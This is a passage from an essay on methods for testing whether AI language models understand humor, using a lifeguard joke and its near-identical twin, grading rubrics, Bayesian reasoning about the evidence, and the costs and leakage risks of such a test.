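Questions can give hints too. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse was reading people's faces, since it failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. A prompt that begins "Explain this joke" similarly gives away the answer to the first question. The prompt should therefore be neutral, and the model should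 answer each question in a new conversation, because asking what would ruin a joke reveals that there is one.

A model may also fail because it lacks a fact. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such background knowledge separately. Here, that would mean asking the model whether lifeguards have to be able to swim.

Finally, each model should answer every question several times. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall scores hardly changed, but each model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. A single answer about the lifeguard could easily have been different.

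### The people who take the test

People and models need to take the same test under the same conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that experimenters often give people instructions and practice trials but give models neither. *CogGym* (2026) shows that equal treatment is practical on a large scale by converting experiments from more than 30 laboratories into a common format for both.

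Each person should see either the joke or its twin, because someone who sees both will notice the changed word. Researchers can give a model both versions in separate conversations, with no memory of the first carried into the second.

Researchers should report results for experts and non-experts separately, since a professional caption expert and a group of graduate students scored 47 points apart when matching captions to New Yorker cartoons. They should also report where the non-experts grew up and whether they were reading in their first language, since both may affect their scores.

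### Grading the answers

A rubric for each joke should list every reasonable reading the writers and trial readers can find, and graders should be able to add others. *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) proposes four useful criteria for an explanation. The explanation should rely only on the text and stated common sense, give the reason the joke works or fails, identify the true mechanism, and add no unsupported facts. The word "true" in the third criterion is a problem because some jokes have more than one mechanism.

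Graders should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. They should also have to justify their scores. *Humor in Pixels* (2025), a test about online comics, required this and encouraged graders to quote the accurate or inaccurate part of an explanation. A grader who has to quote any mistake must read past the first line before giving a high score.

Using a model as the grader saves a lot of time, but its judgment needs checking. When Loakman and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5 score their joke explanations, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.64 for accuracy and 0.60 for completeness. Those correlations are strong enough for spotting a large difference between models but too weak for judging individual answers. Ivanova also warns that the grader may fail on the same jokes as the model being tested. She recommends using a different class of model as the grader and comparing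 its scores with people's on both easy and hard items.

### One joke through the whole test

The test's designers would first search for earlier versions of the lifeguard joke. Lifeguards who can't swim are an old comic idea, so the theme is familiar even if nobody has used this wording. Half of a trial group would then read the joke and the other half its twin. The pair would stay in the test only if most readers of the joke found a point in it and most readers of the twin found none.

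This trial favors people, because it removes jokes that people don't get. The human scores must therefore come from a different group of people, and even then a small human lead would mean little. The trial has much less effect on the comparison between a model's answers to the joke and its answers to the twin.

The table shows what graders might accept.

| Question | An answer that earns credit | An answer that doesn't |
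|---|---|---|
| Is this a joke? | Yes for "taking", no for "giving" | Yes for both |
| What is its point? | The lessons offered as proof of his dedication show that he can't do his job | His dedication takes an unexpected turn |
| Which small change would ruin it? | "Giving" for "taking", or "Spanish" for "swimming" | "Committed" for "dedicated" |
| Who would miss it? | Someone who doesn't know that lifeguards rescue swimmers | Someone with no sense of humor |
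| What follows about the characters? | Swimmers are in danger when he is on duty | He will soon get a promotion |

The speaker could be a proud manager who hasn't noticed that the lifeguard swims poorly, or a sarcastic colleague who has. The rubric should give full credit for either reading, because both depend on the lifeguard's poor swimming.

Suppose a model explains the joke perfectly but produces this explanation for the twin, "The irony is that a lifeguard should already know how to swim." That explanation fits the joke but not the twin. If the model makes this error in all three runs, and correctly answers in a separate conversation that swimming teachers can swim, the error isn't due to missing knowledge. The words "lifeguard" and "swimming lessons" were probably enough to produce the explanation.

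Suppose the model rejects the twin but suggests ruining the joke by changing "dedicated" to "committed". It can tell the two versions apart, but it may not know which words the joke depends on. A single score for the whole item would hide that, so testers should also report the results for each question separately.

### How much the evidence is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these results. Consider two possibilities: the model works out jokes like this one, or it relies on recall and surface cues. A real model may do some of each, but two possibilities keep the arithmetic simple. Then

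new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if it works jokes out ÷ probability of the result if it doesn't)

The table starts from even odds. Its probabilities are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

| Result | If it works jokes out | If it doesn't | New odds | Probability that it works jokes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It explains a famous joke | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| It explains a fresh joke | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
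| It explains a fresh joke and rejects the twin | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| It explains a fresh joke and accepts the twin | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |

The famous joke hardly changes the odds. The fresh joke changes them a great deal, although the model's answer may be no better written.

The figures for the twin assume that a model that works jokes out rejects 80 percent of twins, and one that doesn't rejects 20 percent. So 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8, and 0.02 is 0.1 × 0.2. Multiplying them assumes independence, meaning that for either kind of model, explaining the joke makes it no more or less likely to reject the twin. That may well be false, because a surface cue good enough to produce the right explanation might also help with the twin. If a model that doesn't work jokes out rejected 60 percent of the twins after explaining the joke, 0.02 would become 0.06, the odds would be 12 to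 1, and the probability would be 92 percent.

The same assumption makes it risky to multiply the odds across a hundred jokes. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that a model without comprehension has found a shortcut that works as well as comprehension throughout the test. Then any set of results is at least one-fiftieth as likely without comprehension as with it, so the odds of comprehension can never exceed 50 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent. The lifeguard and his twin had already brought the probability to 97 percent. More jokes of the same kind would make the score more precise, but only different kinds of jokes and questions could make the shortcut less likely.

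### Results that should change people's minds

Someone who believes that models get jokes should become less confident if a model explains fresh jokes well but explains their twins just as readily. In the table, accepting the twin lowers the probability from 90 percent to 69. Confidence should also fall if the model scores much worse on jokes by an unfamiliar writer. But if people make the same mistakes, the jokes may be at fault.

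A sceptic who sees a 10 percent chance that a model understands humor should raise that only to 14 percent if the model succeeds on a famous joke, but to 80 percent if it succeeds on a new joke paired with a rejected near-copy. Even if the model matched people on both versions, across many writers and all five questions, and did so again with new jokes a year later, the sceptic could still suspect a shortcut. But they would need to back that suspicion with a prediction, such as a kind of joke on which the shortcut should fail.

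Sceptics and believers tend to make opposite mistakes about single results. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who cheats and passes with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. It argues that researchers readily suspect models of passing like the cheat but rarely consider that they may be failing like the anxious student. A model that explains the lifeguard joke but gets the answer format wrong has failed the test for a reason unrelated to jokes.

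No set of answers from a model can settle P3, because the dispute is over whether understanding a joke also requires amusement or grounding. Answers give only indirect evidence for P2, so experiments on models' internal workings would still be useful.

### Cost and a short life

Good jokes are expensive. Toplyn and Amir used software to write the texts for their test, partly to make sure they were new. They estimate that professional writers would have cost orders of magnitude more. Their seven raters received $50 each.

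Grading a test of 120 pairs would cost about £1,300 to £1,700 per model, at the £15 to £20 an hour that Zangari and Marcuzzo paid their student annotators. With five questions about each joke and two about each twin, a model gives 840 answers, or 2,520 over three runs. If two graders each marked every answer, at a minute per answer, they would need 84 hours between them. Even then, a score of 80 percent on 120 jokes would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and halving that margin would take four times as many jokes.

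Computing is usually cheap, but Mitchell reports that a pre-release version of o3 used nearly $5,000 of it for each puzzle in one well-known test. Researchers who test models on jokes should report how much computing each model used, because a model that tries thousands of interpretations is doing something different from a person who gets the joke in a second.

The test would not stay useful for long. MacNeil notes that models reached human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, in less than 18 months, and on 65 percent of the tasks in another collection within a year. Some of that was real progress, which a joke test should be able to detect. The organizers would have to keep the jokes private to tell progress from leaked answers. But testing a commercial model means sending the jokes to the company that runs it, after which they are no longer entirely private.

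The organizers could therefore write a new batch of jokes every year, test people on it, and give each new model both the old batch and the new one. If people find the two batches equally hard but the model does much better on the old one, the old jokes have probably leaked. Every result needs a date and the exact version of the model, because companies can change a model without changing its name. Once a batch has leaked, the organizers can publish it so that readers can judge the jokes and the grading for themselves.
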